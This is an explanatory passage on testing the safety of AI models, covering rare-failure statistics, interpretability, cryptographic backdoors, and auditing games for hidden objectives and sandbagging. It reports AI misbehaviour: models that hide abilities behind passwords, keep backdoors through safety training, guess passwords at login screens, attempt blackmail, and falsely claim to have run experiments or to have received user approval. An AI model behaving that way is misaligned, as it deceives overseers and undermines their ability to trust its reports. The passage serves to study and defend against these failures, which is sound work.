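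Angell and colleagues put 313 plainly harmful requests to five small AI models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

These counts are sensitive to grader errors. If a grader wrongly flags an average of one safe reply in 10,000, then sampling 10,000 replies per request would produce at least one "harmful" reply for about 63% of requests, even from a perfectly safe model. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this grader was much more accurate than that, so the difference between sampling one reply and sampling 10,000 is probably mostly real.

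*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to work without the unsafe version. It samples only from the original AI model, and uses the model's internal activity to keep shifting effort towards half-finished replies that seem to be heading for the rare event.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method for estimating the probability of rare behaviour without access to an AI model's internals. RareTrap works in stages. It sends the model a batch of prompts, keeps the tenth that produce the worst replies, generates variations of these whose replies are at least as bad, keeps the worst tenth again, and so on. If three stages each keep a tenth, and 20% of the final batch produce replies that count as severe, the estimated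 probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Eshra and colleagues used RareTrap to measure how often AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long replies. It can take as few as 200 prompts. The prompts come from a mathematical recipe, not from users, so the researchers say the results are useful for comparing AI models but are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

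A climb like this works only if there are near misses to build on. A search for absurdly long replies has them, because a fairly long reply is a step towards an absurdly long one. Machine B refuses after one particular sequence of 40 inputs, and its outputs show no near misses. After 39 correct inputs it complies exactly as it did after the first, so someone watching only its outputs would have no reason to keep one sequence rather than another.

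### Extrapolating the tail

A developer might test 1,000 prompts without seeing a behaviour and still need to know what will happen on the next 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, uses near misses to forecast this. Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier estimated the probability that an AI model would produce one particular token on prompts from an artificial distribution. Jones and colleagues wanted to forecast more general behaviours.

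A prompt that fails to produce a behaviour still has some probability, called its elicitation probability, of producing it on another try. The forecast starts from this fact and takes five steps.

1. Draw test prompts from the same distribution as the prompts expected in deployment.
2. Measure each prompt's elicitation probability. For a fixed piece of text, the researchers can calculate this from the probabilities that the AI model assigns to each token, so they can measure one in a million without sampling a million replies.
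3. Convert each probability P into a score, −log(−log P), which is higher for riskier prompts.
4. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment. For 100,000 prompts, that is the top 1 in 100,000.

If the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt is written as 10^−d, the straight line means the method assumes that d shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if d is 6 for the riskiest prompt in a typical hundred and 4 for the riskiest in a thousand, the factor is two thirds, and the forecast continues as follows.

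| Number of prompts | d | Chance that the riskiest prompt produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

A developer who checked only whether the behaviour had occurred would have seen no cases in the first thousand prompts. According to the forecast, the next hundred thousand include a prompt that produces the behaviour one time in 60.

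The assumption about d comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, and then check whether their forecasts come true.

In the main test, an AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making it. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250.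 It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, and underestimating is the worse mistake here.

They also generated 100,000 standing instructions of the kind businesses write to set up an assistant, and asked an AI model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The gap was narrower in the cases a developer would care about most, where no tested instruction had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. There the forecasts were off by 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

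These are good results for such a hard problem, but the tests were somewhat easier than deployment would be. Most of the chemistry forecasts were of the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which is only a proxy for useful instructions. The "deployments" were more prompts from the same generator, at most a thousand times as many as in the test. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to billions of prompts, but nobody has checked. They didn't study what happens when deployment prompts come from a different distribution, and they note that attackers may change their prompts in response to the AI model.

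Angell and colleagues removed one of these weaknesses by using importance sampling to measure the probability of any harmful reply, rather than one exact sentence. They report that estimates for a set of test requests can predict both average and worst-case harm on requests outside the set. They also found that innocently rewording a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, which is a good reason not to rely on the measured risk of any single wording. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that Jones and colleagues' method forecasts their worst cases more accurately. The training splits each set of tasks at random into a small "test" and a large "deployment", so it also relies on the test being similar to the deployment.

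### Rare by chance, or waiting for a condition

Two agents can have the same failure rate today and very different failure rates later. Agent C occasionally slips and wipes the wrong database, in one task in 10 million, whatever the task. Agent D never slips in this way, but it assumes that any database whose name begins with "temp" is temporary, and wipes it when it needs space. At present, almost all such databases are temporary. The exception is a weather company's live database called "temperature", which comes up in one task in 10 million.

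| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in a billion tasks today | About 100 | About 100 |
| Chance of seeing a failure in 30 million random customer tasks | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of seeing a failure in 30 million sandbox tasks without a live "temp" database | 95% | 0% |
| Failure rate after a popular tool starts naming live databases "template", so that they appear in 1% of tasks | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |

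Let T be the condition that sets off the failure. The overall failure rate is

P(T) × P(failure given T) + P(not T) × P(failure given not T)

Tests that never include T measure only the second term. The 3/n bound is therefore valid for that term but places no limit on the first, which accounts for all of the danger from Agent D.

Even a test that samples today's customers fairly can go out of date, because P(T) depends on the world rather than the agent. In the table, Agent D's failure rate rises 100,000-fold although nobody has retrained it or changed its instructions. Someone who knows about the condition can also cause it deliberately, as with machine B. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 1993 that software tends to fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under increasing stress that engineers could measure, and that its reliability in one environment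 is weak evidence of its reliability in another.

Neither way of going beyond the 3/n bound helps the company here. Importance sampling works only if the test sometimes produces the condition, and a tester who doesn't know about "temp" has no reason to make it more common. Tail extrapolation needs near misses, but Agent D's elicitation probability is zero for every database with another name, so the ten riskiest test prompts show no trend that could be extrapolated to "temperature". Williams and colleagues concede that reweighting would not be enough for failures that arise from new tools and that old conversations don't sufficiently elicit.

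Strictly speaking, an AI model with the randomness in its word choice switched off has no chance failures, because every failure follows from some exact input. The bound's validity depends on whether the inputs that cause the failure are scattered through the traffic that the tests draw on or belong to a situation that the tests leave out. Many real failures will combine chance with a condition that raises the risk from negligible to, say, one in 50.

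A tester who has found a failure may be able to tell fairly easily which kind it is by rerunning the task a few hundred times and then changing one feature at a time. A random slip like Agent C's will almost never recur, while Agent D will wipe "temperature" on every run and stop as soon as the tester renames it. Without a known failure, testers have to search for one, for instance with a program that keeps adjusting prompts to provoke it. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can find failures too contrived ever to occur, and can miss real ones by searching among the wrong kinds of input. A search can easily miss a deliberately planted trigger for the same reason.

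### One failure against none

A single failure proves that the AI model can behave that way, provided the failure isn't a grader's mistake or a fault in the sandbox. The test doesn't have to be representative, and the number of attempts doesn't matter. For example, Anthropic's blackmail scenarios were contrived, but they still showed that a model can attempt blackmail.

A clean result supports only the claim that the failure rate is below some bound, at some level of confidence, for tasks like those in the test. The claim also assumes that the tasks were independent and that the grader would have noticed a failure. If any of these conditions does not hold, the claim is weaker or unsupported. Even if they all hold, the result does not show that the agent will never fail.

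Restarting the count of clean runs after fixing a failure can be misleading, because the repair may not work and may introduce new faults. Salako and Muhammad (2025) discuss a rule from Littlewood and Wright that therefore treats the fix as if it had changed nothing. In their example, an assessor with no strong prior beliefs needs 4,602 clean runs to be 99% confident that the next 46 will also be clean. If one failure occurs, the total rises to 9,229, and the assessor must also rule out the possibility that the software was free of faults to begin with.

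The chance that failure is impossible can matter a lot when a system will run for a very long time. As the number of future tasks grows, any fixed failure rate above zero makes a failure almost certain, so the chance of never failing shrinks to the chance that failure is impossible. Salako and Muhammad's results imply that clean tests alone can't raise the minimum an assessor can guarantee for that chance. An assessor might start out 50% confident that the agent can't wipe a live database, knowing nothing else about its failure rate. After a billion clean tasks, the assessor can still guarantee only 50%, because the true rate might be above zero but too small for the tests to detect.

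Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good engineering practice is evidence of this other kind, which bears on whether a fault exists rather than how often it would show. The company might get such evidence for the coding agent by giving it a database login without permission to delete anything, and then checking the permissions on the server. That check covers "temperature" and "template" even if nobody has thought of them.

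## Can examining the inside of an AI model reveal behaviour that tests miss?

Checking the permissions on a server works because the server follows short written rules, but a trained AI model has no such rules to read. It contains billions of numbers, called parameters, that were adjusted during training, and it computes new numbers, called activations, for each piece of text it processes. Researchers can record and alter both. If they could work out from these numbers how the coding agent decides what to wipe, they might find Agent D's assumption about "temp" before a weather company becomes a customer.

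That would take structural validity, the strictest of Zeigler's grades. A test arrangement has it if the tools, memory and users work as they do in deployment. A researcher's explanation of the AI model has it if the steps it describes correspond to steps the model takes.

### Building the test from real parts

Testers can make a test more like deployment by using the same parts. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the automated auditor Petri real standing instructions, tool definitions and codebases for audits of reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task without doing what the task was for. The average score on their measure of how hard audit transcripts are to distinguish from real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so the less realistic audits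 had produced about the same result for this behaviour.

Some parts of real use are harder to simulate, and Anthropic lists several that its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 does not fully reproduce. When a scenario involves several AI agents, the investigating model plays all of them except the one being tested, and they may not interact as real ones would. The audit also includes few very long sessions, although it may take many turns to talk a model into misbehaving.

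Even if testers copied every customer's project exactly, only the copy of the weather company's project would expose Agent D. A correct explanation of how the agent works could cover the projects that nobody has copied.

### An explanation as a map of the network

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a general theory of what makes an explanation of a neural network correct. The theory requires a kind of homomorphism, like the one between the six-state traffic light and its three-state model. Each fact in the explanation must correspond to something in the network, and a change to one must have the same effect as the matching change to the other. The engineer could watch the light move through all six states, but a network has far too many states for that, so researchers make changes inside it and observe the effects.

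Suppose the coding agent sometimes wipes a database to free up disk space. Researchers propose that the agent works out whether the database is live (L = 1) or scratch (L = 0) and whether the disk is full (F = 1) or not (F = 0), then wipes the database only if F = 1 and L = 0. According to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applies the method to an AI model called Alpaca, an explanation can count as faithful only relative to an alignment, a claim about where in the network each fact is represented. The researchers claim that a group of 50 activations represents L, which they can test with an interchange intervention.

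1. Choose a base input, such as a scratch database and a full disk. The agent wipes the database.
2. Choose a source input, such as a live database and a full disk. The agent leaves the database alone.
3. Run the agent on the source input and record the 50 activations.
4. Run the agent on the base input again, but overwrite the 50 activations with the recorded ones. Let everything else proceed as usual.
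5. Make the same change in the explanation. F keeps its base value of 1, while L takes its source value of 1, so the explanation predicts that the agent will not wipe the database.
6. Compare the two. If the agent now spares a scratch database that it would normally have wiped, it agrees with the explanation on this pair of inputs.

One agreement proves little, because the 50 activations might carry the agent's final decision instead of L, and the swap would then have had the same effect. A different source input, such as a scratch database with plenty of disk space, can separate these possibilities. L is 0 in both inputs, so the explanation predicts that the agent will still wipe the database after the swap. If the activations carry the decision, the agent will adopt the source's decision and leave the database alone.

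Researchers summarise many swaps by the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps in which the network and the explanation give the same output. The example's four possible situations give 16 ordered pairs of base and source. Suppose the activations do carry the decision. In the eight pairs with a live source, the output of both the explanation and the agent is to leave the database alone. In the eight with a scratch source, the explanation's output depends on whether the base's disk is full, while the agent's depends on whether the source's disk was full, so the two outputs match in only four pairs. The accuracy is therefore 12 out of 16, or 75%, although the agent behaves exactly as the explanation predicts in all four situations when nothing is swapped.

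*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example. A small network gives the right answer to all four of its possible inputs, but its interchange accuracy is 81.25%, because 6 of the 32 possible swaps give results that don't match the explanation. Both networks would have scored perfectly on tests of their outputs alone.

### What partial accuracy leaves open

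*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes perfect agreement, a score of 100%, as unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks. The search is hard partly because a network may spread a fact over many activations, each of which also helps to carry other facts. The method therefore looks for combinations of activations instead of single ones.

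A score of 90% is hard to interpret. The explanation might be right but slightly misplaced in the network, or right for most inputs but wrong for a particular kind. It might also be wrong altogether, since a mistaken explanation scored 75% in the example above. Researchers would have to look at which swaps failed.

Even a perfect score depends on which swaps are tested, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate. Agent D decides whether a database is live partly from its name. If every "temp" database in the researchers' sample really is temporary, the explanation "the agent checks whether the database is live" will pass every swap. Adding a live database named "temperature" to a sample of a million would make at most about one random swap in a million fail.

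The researchers would do better to ask how the agent arrives at L. They could use a live database called "orders" as the base and a scratch one called "temp_1" as the source, then copy only the activations that carry the name from the source run into the base run. If the agent then wipes "orders", they have learned that it relies on names, and they can predict the accident with "temperature" without having thought of that word. They still have to think of examining names, but that is a much easier guess. A tester with the same suspicion could also rename a live database in the sandbox, so examining the agent's internals is most useful when it suggests a suspicion that nobody had.

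### When a finite test is enough

Knowledge of a system's structure can also help testers who never examine its activations. In the 1970s, T. S. Chow and M. P. Vasilevskii independently devised the W-method, which generates a complete test suite. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that a black box that passes such a suite must conform to its specification, provided the box has no more states than the specification.

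Suppose the three-state traffic light also has a "hold" button, which leaves the colour unchanged. The method builds each test from three pieces, which *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) describes in general form.

1. Use a sequence of inputs that reaches one of the states. Pressing nothing gives green, "advance" gives amber, and "advance" twice gives red.
2. From that state, press each button in turn.
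3. Press whatever distinguishes the states from one another. Here "hold" is enough, because the light then shows its current colour.

Some of the resulting sequences are just the beginnings of longer ones, so the tester can drop them. Four remain:

- hold, hold
- advance, hold, hold
- advance, advance, hold, hold
- advance, advance, advance, hold

These 13 button presses, with a restart before each sequence, prove that any box with at most three states will always show the right colour.

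They prove nothing about a box with six states. The controller with the wiring fault passes all four, because its fault shows only at the fourth "advance". To allow for six states, the tester has to press more buttons in the second step. If the specification has n states, the box has at most m, and there are d possible inputs, *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) gives the maximum number of tests as n² × d^(m − n + 1). For the traffic light, that is 3² × 2⁴ = 144. Moore's theorem means the tests can't establish that the box has at most six states, so the tester must learn this from another source, such as a circuit diagram.

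Nobody can use this method directly on a large AI model. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) notes that the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states. For an AI model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each extra state multiplies the number of tests by 50,000. Testing against a one-state specification while allowing for ten extra states would take up to about 5 × 10^51 tests. The real number of extra states has thousands of digits. The method also needs a specification that gives the correct output for every input, and nobody has one for a coding agent.

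It is practical to establish whether small, simple components around the AI model always follow their specifications. Suppose the program that blocks dangerous commands has a four-state specification and distinguishes 12 kinds of command, and a review of its code shows that it can't have more than five states. At most 4² × 12², or 2,304, tests would settle the question.

### A backdoor that nobody can feasibly find

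Examining the inside of a model can also miss a behaviour, at least when someone has hidden it on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by making tiny changes to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

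Their first construction works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and others can check the signature but can't feasibly forge one. The backdoored classifier checks each application for a valid signature hidden in its small details. If there is one, it gives the answer the key holder wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original classifier. A bank that can only submit applications would need to forge a signature to find even one difference between the two classifiers. Seeing some doctored applications wouldn't help the bank make another.

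An auditor who can read the classifier's code might notice the signature check. But the second construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has the complete classifier and all its training data. The malicious trainer runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. No auditor with a realistic amount of computing time can then tell the backdoored classifier from a clean one.

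The second result assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, which is widely believed but unproved. It also covers only two simple kinds of classifier, those based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, and not the deep networks behind chatbots. Both results require a trainer who plants the backdoor deliberately, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce a cryptographic lock. Agent D's assumption about "temp" could be quite easy to find by comparison.

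The results do rule out a fast audit that could certify any given network as free of backdoors. For that assurance, an auditor needs to know something about how the network was trained. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer used them, which would take considerable resources. Further training by the client may not help, because the signature backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the client knows how much the doctored inputs differ from normal ones.

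### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

Hidden misbehaviour in an AI model can be easy to find, impossible to find, or somewhere in between, and researchers study the cases in between by experiment. One team trains a model to misbehave in certain conditions, and another tries to discover what is wrong with it. Because the first team knows the answer, it can measure how well the second team did.

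An early example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained AI models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. The hidden behaviour persisted through standard safety training, including training on prompts designed to provoke it, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In some cases that training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made them look safer than they were.

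In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four teams of researchers a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes dozens of odd habits that the objective produced, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective.

Human auditors can play such a game only once, so Anthropic built an AI agent to play it repeatedly. The agent could chat with the target, search its training data and use tools for examining its activations. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both the training data search and the activation tools were key to winning. Anthropic had also used the same game to develop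 the agent, so these figures may be too high.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, auditors also had to recognise harmless AI models, which none of the earlier auditors had to do. The planted behaviour was sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. A red team of three or four people trained two models to do badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained three harmless models with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging and which were harmless.

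The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using statistical probes of the AI models' activations. It judged only one of the five AI models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and accusing all three harmless ones. The probes correctly indicated deception in a sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered them, and the team had trouble deciding when to trust the results.

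In another 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the AI models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer restored its full performance. This exposed the sandbagger that the team had missed, but some of the harmless AI models improved too, and the final score was still two out of five. A developer who wants to remove sandbagging can use this training without knowing which AI models need it. The study can't give a reliable error rate because it had only one blue team and ten AI models across the practice and final games.

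### Do the tools for looking inside help?

AuditBench lets researchers compare auditing tools on a larger scale. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each attempt, it made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

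| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that writes varied prompts to make the target produce users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus altering the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked from outside the model. Tools for examining or altering activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the AI models that were easiest to audit. On the half of the models trained more strongly against confessing, these tools made the auditing agent slightly worse on average. The honesty tool led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up.

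Sometimes a tool did find the right clue. One AI model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool for reading activations picked out a feature connected with the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and never tried an impossible problem. A better investigator might have tried one, so these results underestimate what the activations contain. The scoring was lenient, however, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty and the test included no clean AI model that it could wrongly accuse.

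Natural language autoencoders produce clues that are easier to read. Anthropic used them to look for signs that a model recognised a test without saying so. Each autoencoder consists of two AI models (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the paragraph alone. Training rewards both for a close reconstruction. The autoencoders in the study recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

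A paragraph can be good enough for reconstruction and still be false. If the text is about a historical dynasty, the paragraph may name a king whom the text never mentions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that with more training, the paragraphs became more useful for predicting behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that long training made the autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks.

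Researchers can check a paragraph by intervening on the model's activations, much as in an interchange. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", the paragraph suggested that it was planning to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the paragraph to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. So the paragraph captured something that affects the output, but not the whole plan.

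According to MindStudio's *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment*, an auditing agent with autoencoders succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts on the AI model with the hidden objective, compared with under 3% without them. It did so without the training data that earlier agents had relied on. This is an advantage for outside auditors who have the AI model but not its training data, though most attempts still failed.

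### Training as a probe

Another approach is to see how easily an AI model learns to misbehave. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train an AI model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let only a small random share of its trainable parameters change. If the model already has the behaviour, this small change should be enough to bring it out, whereas a model that has to learn it from scratch should need a larger change.

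They tried this on five small AI models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the replies, pairing each with a harmless counterpart. Ten methods of tricking the models into revealing this behaviour couldn't tell the models in each pair apart, but training just 5% of the parameters did so for all five pairs. The share matters because neither model learns anything if too few parameters are trained, and both learn if too many are.

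The auditor has to guess the behaviour but doesn't need to know its trigger. The company could train both its own agent and an agent known to check properly on examples of wiping live databases, then compare how fast they learn. If its own agent learned much faster, the company would have reason to search for a trigger, even if nobody had thought of "temp". This is a promising way to look for latent behaviour, but Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method also needs a comparison the auditor can trust, either an AI model without the behaviour or a behaviour the AI model certainly lacks.

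### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

All these success rates come from deliberately planted behaviours, so they could be too high or too low for behaviours that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a network, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that emerged gradually. On the other hand, the red team in the sandbagging game was trying to defeat the auditors, which may have made its planted behaviours harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

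Planting a behaviour can also damage the AI model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 AI models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The trained models' chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original AI model's, and the naturalness of their reasoning to 46.7%. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules by a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that reads provisional words from the middle of a network, became better at revealing the rule in the same AI models that regained the most general ability. So a tool may fail to reveal a planted behaviour partly because the planting damaged the AI model.

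The best check is to try the tools on behaviours that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes pretends to have run code. The AI model showed no sign of this on their test prompts before extra training. After extra training on only 5% of its parameters, it pretended 64% as much as it did after full training. The figure was zero for two comparison behaviours, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search had likewise found prompts that triggered the pretence but none that triggered the other two.

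Autoencoders helped to explain another natural fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The paragraphs the autoencoders produced suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

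In both cases, people had seen the behaviour before anyone looked inside the model. The same is true of a fault that Anthropic found by reviewing the training of Mythos 5.1. Some practice tasks showed a login screen without supplying a password, and rewarded the AI model for guessing one. Anthropic then built new tasks with a login screen and no password, and every Claude model it tested tried to get in every time. About half of the practice environments for using a computer rewarded cheating or left room for it. Reviewing the training material may be a more direct way than examining the network to find behaviour that training instils by accident.

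### How far this has come for frontier AI models

Anthropic used these tools to audit Mythos 5.1. An investigating AI model used an autoencoder to look for places where Mythos 5.1's activations did not match its words. In one coding session, Mythos 5.1 wrote that its new version of a game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run anything. The autoencoder's paragraphs indicated that Mythos 5.1 was inventing the experiment. In other transcripts, Mythos 5.1 seemed to treat the user as having approved an action that the user had never mentioned.

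These findings concern the reasons for misbehaviour that had already happened. Anthropic applied the autoencoder to transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, using activations from an early version of the AI model. Monitoring cannot flag a behaviour that has not yet appeared in a transcript. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of investigations, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluations.

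A developer can sometimes instead rule out one way a model could hide misbehaviour. To avoid detection, an AI model might misbehave at random, and so rarely that it would probably never do so in testing but would occasionally do so in deployment. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless action 1% of the time. It took the action less often than that when the prompt supplied a random string or a procedure for making one. In the three settings where it had to find its own randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 samples. This is some evidence that the model can't carry out such a plan unaided, but it has no bearing on behaviour like Agent D's, which requires neither a plan nor randomness.

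By Zeigler's standard, researchers have established very little structural validity for frontier AI models. They have partial explanations of particular behaviours, and have confirmed some of them by changing activations and watching the output change. Nobody has an explanation of a whole frontier model that survives such checks across its range of inputs, so nobody can use one to predict what the model would do in a situation that no test has produced. If the company examined its coding agent with every tool described here and found nothing, it could reasonably be a little more confident that the agent has no rule like "temp". It couldn't say how much more, because nobody has measured how often these tools miss a naturally arising behaviour that no one already knew about.

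## What do test theory, safety cases and AI rules ask for instead?

Few AI developers use Zeigler's grades by name. Psychologists, safety engineers and regulators have their own ways of deciding whether a test supports a claim. To compare them, suppose the company wants to announce that the coding agent will not delete user data and its main evidence is still the 10,000 clean sandbox tasks.

### Test theory from psychology

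Psychologists have argued for a century about what an intelligence test shows. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adapts their ideas to AI. In this tradition, validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a test, not to the test itself. The paper quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." This is close to Zeigler's rule that a simulation model is valid only for a particular frame.

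An evaluator first decides whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something the evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in an algebra textbook. A construct is an abstract quality, such as mathematical reasoning or trustworthiness, for which there is only indirect evidence. The company's announcement could mean that the agent will delete data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 customer tasks, which is a criterion, or that the agent is careful with data, which is a construct. Customers will probably take it as a promise that the agent is careful, because they want to know how it will treat their own projects, which nobody has tested.

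The framework has five main forms of validity.

| Form | Question for the coding agent | Nearest idea in simulation theory |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover the relevant work, including live databases? | The choice of experimental frame |
| Criterion | Do agents that delete less in the sandbox also delete less among customers? | Replicative or predictive validity, but only as a correlation |
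| Construct | Does a clean record reflect care, or something else such as timidity? | None |
| External | Does the result carry over to other projects, users and tools? | Agreement between the test arrangement and deployment |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the result? For example, do reassured customers stop making backups? | None |

An evaluator always has to check content and external validity, but the other forms of validity may need little work. If the claim is about deletion rates and the company has measured deletion rates, criterion and construct validity are trivially satisfied. The evaluator still has to check whether the tasks cover customers' work and whether the result holds outside the evaluation. On this reading of the claim, the difficulty is the same in test theory as in simulation theory.

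Salaudeen and colleagues apply the framework to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A high score is reasonable evidence that an AI model can answer such questions. To claim that it can answer scientific questions in general, a developer would also need evidence that GPQA scores predict results on other exams. A claim about general reasoning needs still more evidence, because the AI model may have done well by memorising facts. Whether the score is enough therefore depends on how broad the claim is, just as a simulation model that passes in a narrow frame can fail in a wider one.

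Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers based on this work, reduces the method to three questions: what exactly does the developer claim, what did it test, and do the two match? The company claims that customers' data are safe, but it tested the agent on data that nobody needed, so its claim and its test don't match.

### The same words with different meanings

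Psychological test theory and Zeigler's scheme both use the term "predictive validity", but a test can have it under one and not the other. Suppose that among 20 earlier agents, those with higher scores on a written quiz about databases deleted less customer data. If the pattern holds for later agents, a psychologist would say the quiz has predictive validity, a kind of criterion validity. It has none in Zeigler's scheme, because the quiz does not imitate customers' work and produces no deletions to compare with real ones.

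The quiz could still be useful, and it would be much cheaper than a sandbox. But it would work only as long as agents with higher scores also behaved more carefully, and developers could break that link by training their agents to do well on the quiz. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes this as a problem common to AI benchmarks and AI safety training, where a score can keep improving while the quality it is supposed to represent remains uncertain.

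Correlations also help little with rare failures. Suppose five agents delete data in 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 of every million tasks, and each completes 10,000 sandbox tasks that match deployment perfectly. There is an 86% chance that none of them deletes any data in the sandbox. All five then have the same score, so there is no correlation to calculate, even though one agent is five times as likely to delete data as another. Psychologists call this problem restricted range.

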